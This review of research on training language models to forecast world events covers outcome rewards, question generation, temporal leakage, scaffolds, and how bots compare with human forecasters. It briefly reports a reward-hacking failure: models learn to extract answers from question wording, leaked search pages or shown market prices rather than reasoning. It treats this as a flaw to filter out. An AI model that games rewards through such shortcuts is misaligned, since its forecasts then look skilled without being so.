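Levy concludes that the noise usually does active harm. The evidence for that is weak because the average result for random outcomes differs from the format-only result by only about one standard deviation across runs (2.5 points). The test also counted only exact answers, so a model that said 62 instead of 60 got no credit.

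A more serious problem is that Levy's training divided the rewards by their standard deviation. When the true chance is 60% and the model's forecasts are close to it, the division makes a forecast of about 69% the most rewarding. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of a distorted reward. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets the division and says it weakens the thesis's results on outcome training.

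Levy also tried outcome training on real questions from Manifold and Metaculus, giving the models a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise. But Turtel and colleagues trained successfully on 5,000 to 10,000 outcomes without the division, so noise doesn't rule out outcome training when there are enough questions.

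The simulation compared outcomes with perfect probabilities, which no crowd can supply. Suppose a crowd's forecasts for a certain kind of event are always 10 points too high. Their squared error is 0.01, however many events the model trains on. If the true chance is 60%, a single outcome has an expected squared error of 0.24, but for the average of n independent outcomes this falls to 0.24 ÷ n. The average is therefore expected to be more accurate than the crowd once there are more than 24 similar events. That threshold rises to 96 events if the crowd is off by 5 points, and to 600 if it is off by 2.

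*Advancing Event Forecasting* makes the same argument. It recommends market prices for rare kinds of event, such as presidential elections, and outcomes where there are many similar cases. It also suggests using a later market price as the answer to an earlier question. Suppose a rocket faces an engine test in February, which it has a 70% chance of passing, and a launch in March. The launch has a 90% chance of success if the engine passes and 20% if it fails. In December, the chance of a successful launch is

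0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%

The outcome in March has a mean of 69% and a variance of 0.21. An accurate market price after the test is either 90% or 20%, and its variance is only 0.10. The later price is therefore about half as noisy as the outcome, and the crowd no longer has to guess how the test will go. A developer can also use later prices for questions that haven't resolved yet.

### Why good questions are scarce

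Most forecasting questions come from people who write them for prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which limits the supply. Developers also need questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues show that the period these questions can come from is getting shorter, because companies release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them more quickly.

Many of the remaining questions are of little use. In each month that Paleka and colleagues examined, more than half of the questions that resolved on Manifold had fewer than 12 forecasters. Filtering by the number of forecasters removes questions like "Will I lift weights today?", but it also removes sensible questions that few people noticed, especially ones that resolve quickly.

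Question topics also differ by platform. Paleka and colleagues reproduce the figures for ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on several platforms and databases. About half of its Polymarket questions are about sports, while the largest group from Metaculus is about science and technology. Half of all 6,402 questions come from one database of armed conflicts, and those questions all follow one of two templates.

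Most market questions are also yes-or-no questions, which makes the reward noisier. A model that reasons badly will still get the answer right about half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. A question such as "Who will become prime minister?" is much harder to get right by luck.

### Turning news into questions

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* avoids the shortage by generating questions from news. The researchers started with 248,321 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*. DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions for each article, each with background, rules for deciding the answer, and a short answer taken word for word from the article. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then checked the questions.

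| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek-V3 | 744,963 |
| Passed the validity checks | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer removed from the wording | 150,500 |
| Answer is not a number | 62,279 |
| Resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

To pass the validity checks, a question had to be about the future, depend only on the article, and have one definite answer by the publication date. Questions usually failed because the article didn't clearly settle them. Excluding numerical answers removed more than half of the questions remaining at that stage, so the dataset has no questions whose answer is an inflation rate or a vote share.

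The researchers trained a model, OpenForecaster, on the finished dataset, OpenForesight. To check the dataset's quality, they gave Qwen3-32B the questions along with their source articles, and it answered 95% correctly.

More than 40% of the questions that reached the fourth stage contained the answer, even though DeepSeek-V3 had been instructed to avoid this. Llama 4 Maverick fixed about 90% of these by rewriting the passages that revealed the answer, and a simple text search removed the rest.

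The researchers tested the value of this cleaning by training Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data with the same settings:

- With 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting than it was before training.
- With 30,000 questions that had been through the rewriting step but not the other filters, it improved.
- With 10,000 fully filtered questions, it improved more, in both accuracy and Brier score, with a third of the data and training steps.

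The first result probably occurred because the model learned to look for the answer in the question, which earns high rewards in training but is useless for real forecasts. The validation set had only 207 questions, so small differences between the versions wouldn't mean much, but it is hard to attribute a model getting worse with training to chance. *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper presented at a conference in 2026, puts more emphasis on this result and attributes the usefulness of generated questions to careful curation.

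The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on clean subsets of different sizes, and its accuracy and Brier score kept improving up to the full dataset. *Advancing Event Forecasting* cites a similar pattern in ForecastQA, an early set of forecasting questions, where accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training questions. Both results suggest that adding more questions would still help, though neither shows how much of the improvement comes from averaging out noise and how much from covering more subjects.

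#### What the news leaves out

Questions generated from news are biased toward things that happened, as news is. Paleka and colleagues give an example from a dataset that Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren published in 2025. The question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this without already knowing the answer, so a forecaster who knows the questions come from news can safely say Yes.

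Paleka and colleagues measured how much clues in the questions help a model guess the answers. They took a small language model from 2021 and trained it to answer questions without any news. The model has no information about the events, so any success must come mostly from how people or models wrote the questions.

| Questions | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Dai, Teehan and Ren, four options | up to 80% | 25% |
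| The same method with newer models and better prompts | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 55% | 50% |

Adding slightly altered copies of each question that resolve the other way is a partial remedy. Asking open-ended questions also removes the advantage of guessing Yes by default, but it can't supply questions that the news never prompted. For example, if a company shuts down early in the year, few later articles will mention it, so a generator is unlikely to produce a question about its autumn revenue. Someone forecasting a year earlier could reasonably have asked that question, and the answer would have been zero.

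### Search results from the future

Leakage can also come from the evidence. A developer who trains a model on past events has to show it the web as it looked on the forecast date, and the obvious way to do this is with a search engine's date filter.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested search engines' date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, set the filters to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model rated how much each page revealed about later events. With Google, 71% of questions had at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer, and 41% had a page that stated it. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

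The pages gave away the future in several ways:

- **Updates.** For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the search returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
- **Related articles.** A 2016 article on the same subject was clean, but a box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update described Finland joining NATO in 2023.
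- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it saw only pages without leaks, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 when it saw only pages that stated the answer or strongly hinted at it. The gap probably overstates the effect on a typical training run, where leaked pages would appear among many clean ones and some questions would have no leak. The same model rated the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way twice. Even so, a model trained on such results would earn its highest rewards by finding leaked pages and relying on them completely, and no such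 pages exist for events that haven't happened yet.

The order of search results can leak information about later events even if every page is old and harmless by itself, because today's search engine ranks pages using information about which ones later turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the dates limited to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages about US politics.

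Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction markets and pages dated after the forecast date, and removed individual lines that mentioned later facts. They then used Claude Haiku to filter the remaining results one by one. Haiku classified every labeled test example correctly, while the four other models they tried tended to reject valid evidence.

Filtering out an article that its publisher later updated can make a question easier than it was at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that the article may have suggested the wrong outcome before the update. In that case, removing it also removes evidence that would have misled an honest forecaster.

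Afifi and colleagues also hid market prices, which offer models a similar shortcut even though they don't leak information from the future. When the models were shown the price, their Brier scores were between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Hiding it made their scores worse by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training the researchers measured. Showing the price during training therefore gives a model little incentive to learn to do its own research.

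### Answers the model already knows

Even a perfect archive doesn't help if the outcome was in the model's training data. Companies publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and the dates aren't always exact. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, and it returned no record of one. When their prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, it returned the correct date, November 15. This might have been a guess, because by October newspapers were already discussing a meeting. It is safer to use questions whose outcomes came after the model's release date, as long as nobody updates its weights afterward.

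*AlphaBet*, like Afifi and colleagues, trained models only on events from after the models' release. OpenForecaster's training questions go back to January 2024, but its base model, Qwen3, came out in April 2025 and has no published cutoff. Qwen3 usually treated 2024 as the future, but its training data may have included some of the answers. The researchers tested OpenForecaster only on events from after Qwen3's release.

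Even a faint memory can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull from the honest forecast toward the outcome. If the memory moves the forecast a share w of the way, the remaining error is 1 − w times as large, and the Brier score falls by a share of

1 − (1 − w)²

Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens. A memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, lowers the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that full recall would give. Recall helps most when the outcome is surprising, because the honest forecast is then furthest off. In outcome training, the reward would therefore favor recall over reasoning most strongly on questions with surprising outcomes.

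Zhang and Stadie prove that you can't measure leakage by comparing a model's performance on events before and after its cutoff, because models also have more legitimate knowledge about the period around their cutoff. They tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized any of the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 relative to the crowd. A sudden change in scores exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, as is a comparison with a similar model whose training ended earlier.

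Training on one question can also reveal the answer to a later one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to forecast who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in chronological order prevents this, but the model then knows about events right up to each new question, so it practices only short-range forecasts. The order of the questions may matter little in practice, since the OpenForecaster researchers found no notable difference between training in chronological and random order.

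### Dated archives and open questions

The most reliable way to protect against leaks from search is to use an archive that nobody has edited since its pages were saved. OpenForecaster and *AlphaBet* both use CommonCrawl News, a public collection of news pages saved month by month. OpenForecaster searched about a million articles from 60 sources and allowed only those published at least a month before the question resolved.

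The one-month gap exists because newspapers sometimes report events late. If an article from June 20 describes a decision made on June 2, a question based on it might seem to resolve on June 20, and an article from June 5 could reveal the answer. The researchers corrected such dates in their test set but not in the training set, where doing so would have been too expensive. The gap should prevent most of these leaks, but it also hides the latest news.

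An archive also contains only what its owners could save. Reuters and the Associated Press, for example, no longer allow CommonCrawl to copy their articles. The ranking problem also remains if the model that searches the archive was trained on later text. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older search models or simple word matching, though the articles these find may be less relevant.

Developers can avoid this problem by training on questions that are still open. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) took questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market, and kept only those that would resolve after the model had finished searching. The model could use the live web because the answers didn't exist yet. The researchers added questions generated from about 800 websites, with resolution dates three to seven days ahead. They used 680 questions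 for reinforcement learning. As with *FutureWorld*'s next-day questions, keeping the data clean this way limits training to short-horizon forecasts.

### Training on older data

Long-range questions are the hardest to get. If a model's training text ends in June 2026, by December 2026 it can only have been trained on forecasts of events up to six months ahead.

Training on questions that have resolved but whose deadlines are still in the future introduces a serious bias. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different government will fall within ten years, and 5% of the surviving governments fall each year. After one year, five questions have resolved, all to Yes, and the other 95 are still open. A model trained on the resolved questions would learn to answer 100%, although the true ten-year chance is about 40%. Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published datasets, including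 one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early. Using only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this bias.

In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, AI safety researcher Owain Evans suggests a way to get long-range questions that satisfy this rule, which is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, such as the end of 2019. Everything since then, including the pandemic and several wars, would be in the model's future, and five-year questions from 2019 would already have answers. Evans mainly wants to use this to test forecasting methods, but the same questions could be used for outcome training. They would also cover several economic and political periods, which reduces the risk that the model learns patterns specific to a single year.

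The main obstacles to training a vintage model are data and cost. Evans estimates that a large model might need 50 trillion words and cost more than $200 million to train, and much less text is available from earlier periods. One suggestion is to have a model trained only on old text paraphrase it, which adds volume without adding later knowledge. To save money, a developer could train one model on text in chronological order and save a copy when it reaches, for example, the end of 2021. The copy would serve as the vintage model, and the original would continue training on later text.

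Researchers have already built small models of this kind. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models with up to 4 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens in date order, with a separate version for each month from 2013 to 2024. Such models have usually performed much worse than ordinary ones, but the gap narrows as they get larger.

A cheaper option is to train an existing model with an early cutoff. *Advancing Event Forecasting* notes that older models are less capable and lack the recent knowledge that helps with current questions. A vintage model would also lack this knowledge, although searching for news could supply some of it.

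*Advancing Event Forecasting* also proposes ways to train a current model on events from before its cutoff, such as asking about comparisons the model is unlikely to have memorized. In a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, models without special training did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark, even though they had learned about the individual papers. After training on 7,000 such pairs, a model with access to earlier papers was right on 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff.

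Another idea is to invent alternative histories. The developer picks a date when the outcome was still uncertain, then has a model write news articles that lead to the opposite of what happened. If the chance of a successful launch looked like 60% on that date, about 40% of the histories should end in failure, so that the forecasting model doesn't learn the wrong frequencies. The forecasting model has to read the articles, since the outcome it remembers may not be the one in the history it is given. But the invented articles would have to be as ambiguous as real news, or the forecasting model would learn to recognize where the story is heading instead of weighing the evidence.

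## How do trained forecasters compare with prompted models and with people?

A developer can avoid most of these data problems by not training a forecaster. The main alternative is to run a general model from a leading company inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that has the model research the question, forecast several times and combine the answers.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial system of this kind, from the company FutureSearch, for the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. The system used subagents (copies of the model that each research part of the question) and answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A system from its rival Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong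 in the same way.

### Research, repeat, average, correct

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a typical design. Several agents search the web independently, each choosing new queries based on what it has found, and each writes a forecast. A supervisor model compares their reasoning, runs further searches to settle disagreements, and gives a single probability. Platt scaling then adjusts that probability. Dai and colleagues found that this simple rescaling worked almost as well as a trained calibrator.

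Murphy uses averaging instead of a supervisor. Gemini 3.1 Pro takes up to ten steps on each question, the whole process runs five times, and the system averages the log odds of the five forecasts. If the runs give 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the result is 76%. Platt scaling then adjusts it:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

The developer fits a and b to past forecasts and outcomes. If the past forecasts were too extreme, a will be below 1. With a = 0.8 and b = 0, the 76% becomes 71%. If the past forecasts were too cautious, a will be above 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the 76% becomes 85%.

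Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has measured how much these scaffolds help. It runs tournaments for forecasting bots and gives each bot a peer score, which is 100 times the difference between the bot's log score and the average of its rivals'. A bot that scores 10 gave about 10% more probability to what happened than its rivals did, such as 55% instead of 50%. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the top five bots with scaffolds in the fall of 2025 beat versions without them by 5 to 11 points per question. New general models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold helped as much as roughly nine months of model progress.

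It is less clear which parts of a scaffold matter. Research almost certainly does, since *Forecast-Dojo* found that search tools improved the accuracy and Brier scores of all 12 models it tested. The evidence on other choices comes mainly from surveys of bot makers and changes from season to season. In the fall of 2025, winners who capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum tended to do better than winners who didn't (a correlation of 0.48), but in the spring of 2026, the correlation across all bots with enough forecasts was −0.03. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* compared 33 features of the spring bots with their scores and found no significant relationships after correcting for the number of tests. Bots that averaged several forecasts even tended to score slightly lower, though this could easily be chance in a sample of about 40 bots.

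### Mantic's experiment

Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, tested whether outcome training could improve an already good pipeline. Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison describe the experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines.

Mantic's pipeline has a research phase and a prediction phase. If the question is whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026, research agents look for reports of a military buildup in the Caribbean, statements by Donald Trump and news about Venezuela's economy. They summarize their findings in a prompt, which a second model uses to make the forecast. Mantic trained only this second model, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that Turtel and colleagues also used to compare rewards.

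The model doesn't write down a probability directly. It uses a tool to describe when the event might happen, as a weighted mixture of scenarios that each have their own distribution over dates. Suppose the question is whether a prime minister will resign before June. The model might give a weight of 30% to a scenario in which the budget fails, with a 60% chance of resignation before June, and 70% to one in which the budget passes, with a 10% chance. The forecast is then

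0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%

The training data was about 10,000 generated questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", dated from August 2024 to December 2025. Mantic did the research for each question once, before training, and stored the prompts. The reward was the Brier score. Training used eight rollouts per question and did not divide by the standard deviation.

The test used yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament of the second quarter of 2025, scored with Metaculus's baseline score. If p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the score is

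100 × (1 + log₂ p)

averaged over all questions. Perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 0. The last column of the table converts each score back into the probability that, if the forecaster had given it to the true outcome every time, would have earned the same score.

| Forecaster | Baseline score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always 18.8%, the Yes rate in the previous tournament | 22.3 | 58% |
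| GPT-OSS-120B with research and tools, untrained | 38.6 | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with research and tools, trained | 45.8 | 69% |

Before training, the model did worse than every frontier model in the comparison. After training, it did slightly better than the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, which had the same research and tools. The post includes no significance test for that lead, so it is safer to treat the two models as about equal. The 7-point gain matters more because it comes from comparing the same model before and after training, with the same pipeline.

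Mantic also trained the model without the research or the mixture tool. Its score rose by only about 3 points and never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model got with both. A lack of information could explain this, since training can't supply facts missing from the prompt, such as a troop movement. But Mantic removed the research and the tool together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

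The test also used past questions, and the training set overlapped with it in time. Research prompts for training questions from after the second quarter of 2025 may have mentioned events that decided test questions. Any leak is probably small, because outcome training adjusts the model according to what it writes and doesn't train it to reproduce the prompt. Still, a live test would be more convincing. Mantic's bot beat most professional forecasters in the Fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, but that bot wasn't fine-tuned. According to Metaculus, nobody had deployed the post's experimental combination of trained and general models as of May 2026.

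### Why different errors are valuable

Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts from the models it had tested. The best one used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which gave the trained model 40% of the weight. The trained model was barely more accurate than Gemini, so its larger weight can't be due to accuracy alone, and it also made different errors from the other models.

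For example, suppose three models' forecasts differ from the best possible ones by the same amount on average. The first two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the third model's errors. Averaging the first two reduces the squared error by only 5%, because they are usually wrong together. The best weighted average of all three reduces it by 26%, with 47% of the weight on the third model and 26% on each of the others.

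The real weights were similar. In the best mixture of the trained model with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which make similar forecasts, the trained model got 56% of the weight. Mantic also removed each model in turn and found the best combination of those left. Removing Grok 4 worsened the forecasts most, followed by removing the trained model, while the other models could be replaced with little or no loss. Mantic hadn't trained Grok to forecast, so special training isn't the only source of useful differences between models.

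Mantic seems to have chosen the weights using the same questions it used to measure the result. The weights therefore probably fit those questions better than they would fit new ones, which makes the exact 40% less reliable than the general finding.

### Bots against professionals

Mantic's experiment compared models only with one another. The best evidence on how models compare with people comes from a series of Metaculus tournaments, in which ten professional forecasters and a group of bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combines each team's forecasts (using the median for yes-or-no questions), and compares the two teams' log scores. A negative difference means the professionals did better.

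| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

Metaculus found no sign that the bots were improving through the second quarter of 2025, whose tournament supplied Mantic's test questions. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave about 57% to what happened when the professionals gave it 70%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a year later the professionals led by only 0.26 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

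This doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the last interval in the table, which is calculated from the p-value, would allow a real lead of about 6 points for either side. Individual professionals also still did well in the summer, when four of them beat every bot and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The spring averages were close, but Metaculus found that the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions. When the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and ahead on numerical ones (+3.47), though that comparison included only 21 numerical questions.

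Adding more bots didn't help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging removes errors that differ from bot to bot, but it can't make up for including many bots that are much less accurate.

The gap was also small in other contests. According to Alexander, people took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and Preseen's bot came third. On August 20, bots held the first, fourth and fifth places in the summer Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who now works with Preseen, cites these placings in explaining a change of mind from a year earlier, when de Neufville thought the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. But de Neufville compares Cup results to exhibition matches, and each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins.

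### The parity result on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In the fall of 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still ahead. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

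By July 2026, AI models had probably closed the gap with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

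The human forecasts date from 2024, so the superforecasters and the new systems mostly answered different questions. The institute compares them using a statistical adjustment, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. The criticism is fair, but ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median forecast, so they still get some benefit from being a group.

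Good Judgment's other main objection is that systems can see the current crowd forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which make up about half of ForecastBench. A system that copies the market price will look as skilled as the market without using any judgment of its own. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many forecasters on ForecastBench did better than copying the market price. As of August 11, 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price. None had beaten it after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 tests would look significant by luck at the usual 5% level. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but ForecastBench's market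 questions can't show that either has much information the market lacks.

The other half of the benchmark avoids this problem because its questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results for these questions. The institute notes that such questions suit language models, which can look up large amounts of data and calculate base rates quickly.

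Earlier claims of parity rested on backtests. *AIA Forecaster*, for instance, had a Brier score of 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two past rounds of ForecastBench. Metaculus doubted such results because leaks are hard to rule out. The 2026 tournaments are much stronger evidence, since nobody knew the answers when the bots made their forecasts.

### What a tournament can show about training

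A tournament ranks whole systems, so a bot's place depends on its research, averaging and bugs as well as its model. GreeneiBot2 won in the spring of 2026. Its developer describes running several search services in parallel and using forecasts from commercial models, but doesn't mention special training. Mantic's bot came fourth, but we can't credit the training experiment for that ranking unless we know the bot used the trained model.

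Some trained models have done well on live questions. Foresight-32B, which Turtel and colleagues trained in *Future-as-Label*, reached first place on the sports section of a live benchmark called ProphetArena. Torchcast, a company that combines models it has trained with commercial ones, had the top three submissions on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July. But neither result shows how the same system would have done without the training, so Mantic's comparison of one model before and after training is better evidence of what training adds, even though it used past questions.

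Close scores in a tournament also don't mean that the bots are calibrated, because the log score depends on discrimination as well. Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two tournaments and improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Platt scaling only rescales the probabilities and adds no information about individual events, so the improvement must have come from fixing miscalibration. Mantic's post reports no calibration error, so the 7 points may partly reflect better calibration that rescaling could have achieved with less compute.

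### More training or better general models?

One argument for scaling up outcome training is that little of it has been done so far. Mantic used about 10,000 questions and a model well behind the frontier, and it plans to train larger models and let them search for their own evidence. Metaculus notes that published experiments have trained only open models, which have at best caught up with the frontier, and asks what would happen if a company trained its best closed model the same way. If that model also gained 7 points, it would be clearly ahead of anything in Mantic's comparison.

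A stronger forecaster would probably gain less from training, because a weak one has more errors to correct. In several of the earlier experiments, much of the improvement came from calibration. But training can be worthwhile even if it doesn't produce the best forecaster. Afifi and colleagues trained a small model that matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about a twentieth of the cost, and Mantic's model was useful in combination with other forecasters because its errors differed from theirs.

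The opposing case is that general models improve so fast that special training soon becomes unnecessary. Mantic's gain can be put on the same scale as Metaculus's peer scores, since the baseline score uses logarithms to base 2 and the peer score uses natural ones:

7.2 × ln 2 ≈ 5 points

At 0.9 points a month, that is five or six months of general progress. The conversion is rough because the questions were different, but it fits the estimate in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that general models are about six months behind specialized systems and would match the best people by the end of 2026. A newer general model may overtake a trained open model soon after its training ends. The developer would then have to start again with a newer model and questions from after that model's cutoff.

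De Neufville argues that judgment matters less in forecasting than it seems, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. Preseen's agent, for example, read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. An AI system gets better at this kind of work as its general reading and research skills improve, even without a reward for forecasting.

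However, newer general-purpose models don't always forecast better. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same basic prompt, differing only in their model, settings or news source. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, about the same as the much older o3 at 8.5. The margins of error overlap, so GPT-5.2 may not be worse than GPT-5.1.

Training and prompting can be combined. A fair test would give a current frontier model a full research pipeline, train one copy on outcomes, and enter both copies in the same live tournament, with the same number of forecasts per question and the same final rescaling. The difference in their scores would measure what training adds to the best available alternative. No published experiment has done this.

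Both approaches may also run into the same limit. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams. They argue that much of the error comes from chance in the events, and that good human forecasters are already close to the minimum possible error. The near-ties of 2026 are consistent with this view, but also with AI systems being in the process of overtaking people. Alexander expects the answer to be clear by about 2028. If the limit is real, further training could still make forecasts cheaper and correct miscalibration, but it couldn't make them much more accurate than those of the best human teams.

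## Does the training carry over to other kinds of question?

Most questions in the 2026 tournaments were about events no more than a few months away, and outcome training has an even shorter range. *FutureWorld*'s questions resolved the next day, and *AlphaBet* reports all forecasts made more than 14 days before a question closed as a single group. Yet people also want forecasts about the next ten or twenty years, and some questions never resolve, such as what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out that it is easier to check whether someone has built a powerful technology than whether they correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

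Developers can't wait decades to reward a forecast, so long-range forecasts will improve only if training on short-range questions carries over to them. The available tests mostly cover smaller changes in the source, format or subject of the questions.

### New sources, formats and subjects

The most varied tests are of OpenForecaster, the 8-billion-weight Qwen model trained on questions generated from news. The main test in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* started with 1,000 questions generated from five outlets that weren't in the training data: Al Jazeera, *Time*, *The Independent*, Fox News and NDTV. The researchers dropped questions that a model with web search couldn't answer, then those whose answers had been public before May 2025. After a manual check, 302 open-ended questions remained, which resolved between May and August 2025.

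OpenForecaster had a better Brier score on these questions than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times as large. It named the right answer more often than the largest Qwen3 model, but less often than some other models. On 86 multiple-choice questions from the FutureX benchmark, it had the highest accuracy by a large margin and nearly the best Brier score. With so few questions, the standard error of an accuracy figure is about 5 percentage points. The tests show how much training can improve a small model, but they are weak evidence of how it would rank today because the rival models date from 2025.

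All the models did gradually worse from May to August, but the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one. The models' own knowledge got older over those months, but for every question they could read articles published up to a month before it resolved, so this isn't quite a test of longer-range forecasting.

The training carried over less well when the format of the questions changed. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions each. One copy got open-ended questions, one got yes-or-no questions from Manifold, and one got half of each. The table shows their results on open-ended questions, using the paper's version of the Brier score. Higher is better, and always stating 0% confidence scores 0.

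| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions | Yes-or-no questions from Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | n/a |
| Yes-or-no | 0.004 | Improved |
| Open-ended | 0.086 | No improvement |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Each kind of training helped mainly with its own format, even though both sets of questions were about events in the news. The Manifold questions went back five years, so the model may already have known many of the answers, which could be why training on them helped so little with open-ended questions. But that wouldn't explain why training on the open-ended questions, which came from *Forbes* articles, didn't help on Metaculus. The final version of OpenForecaster was therefore also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

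The improvement in calibration carried over to other kinds of question. The researchers tested OpenForecaster, without giving it any news, on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam questions). It was better calibrated on all three than the model it was trained from. They suggest using the model's confidence to reduce made-up answers, for example by replacing any answer with less than 10% confidence with "I do not know".

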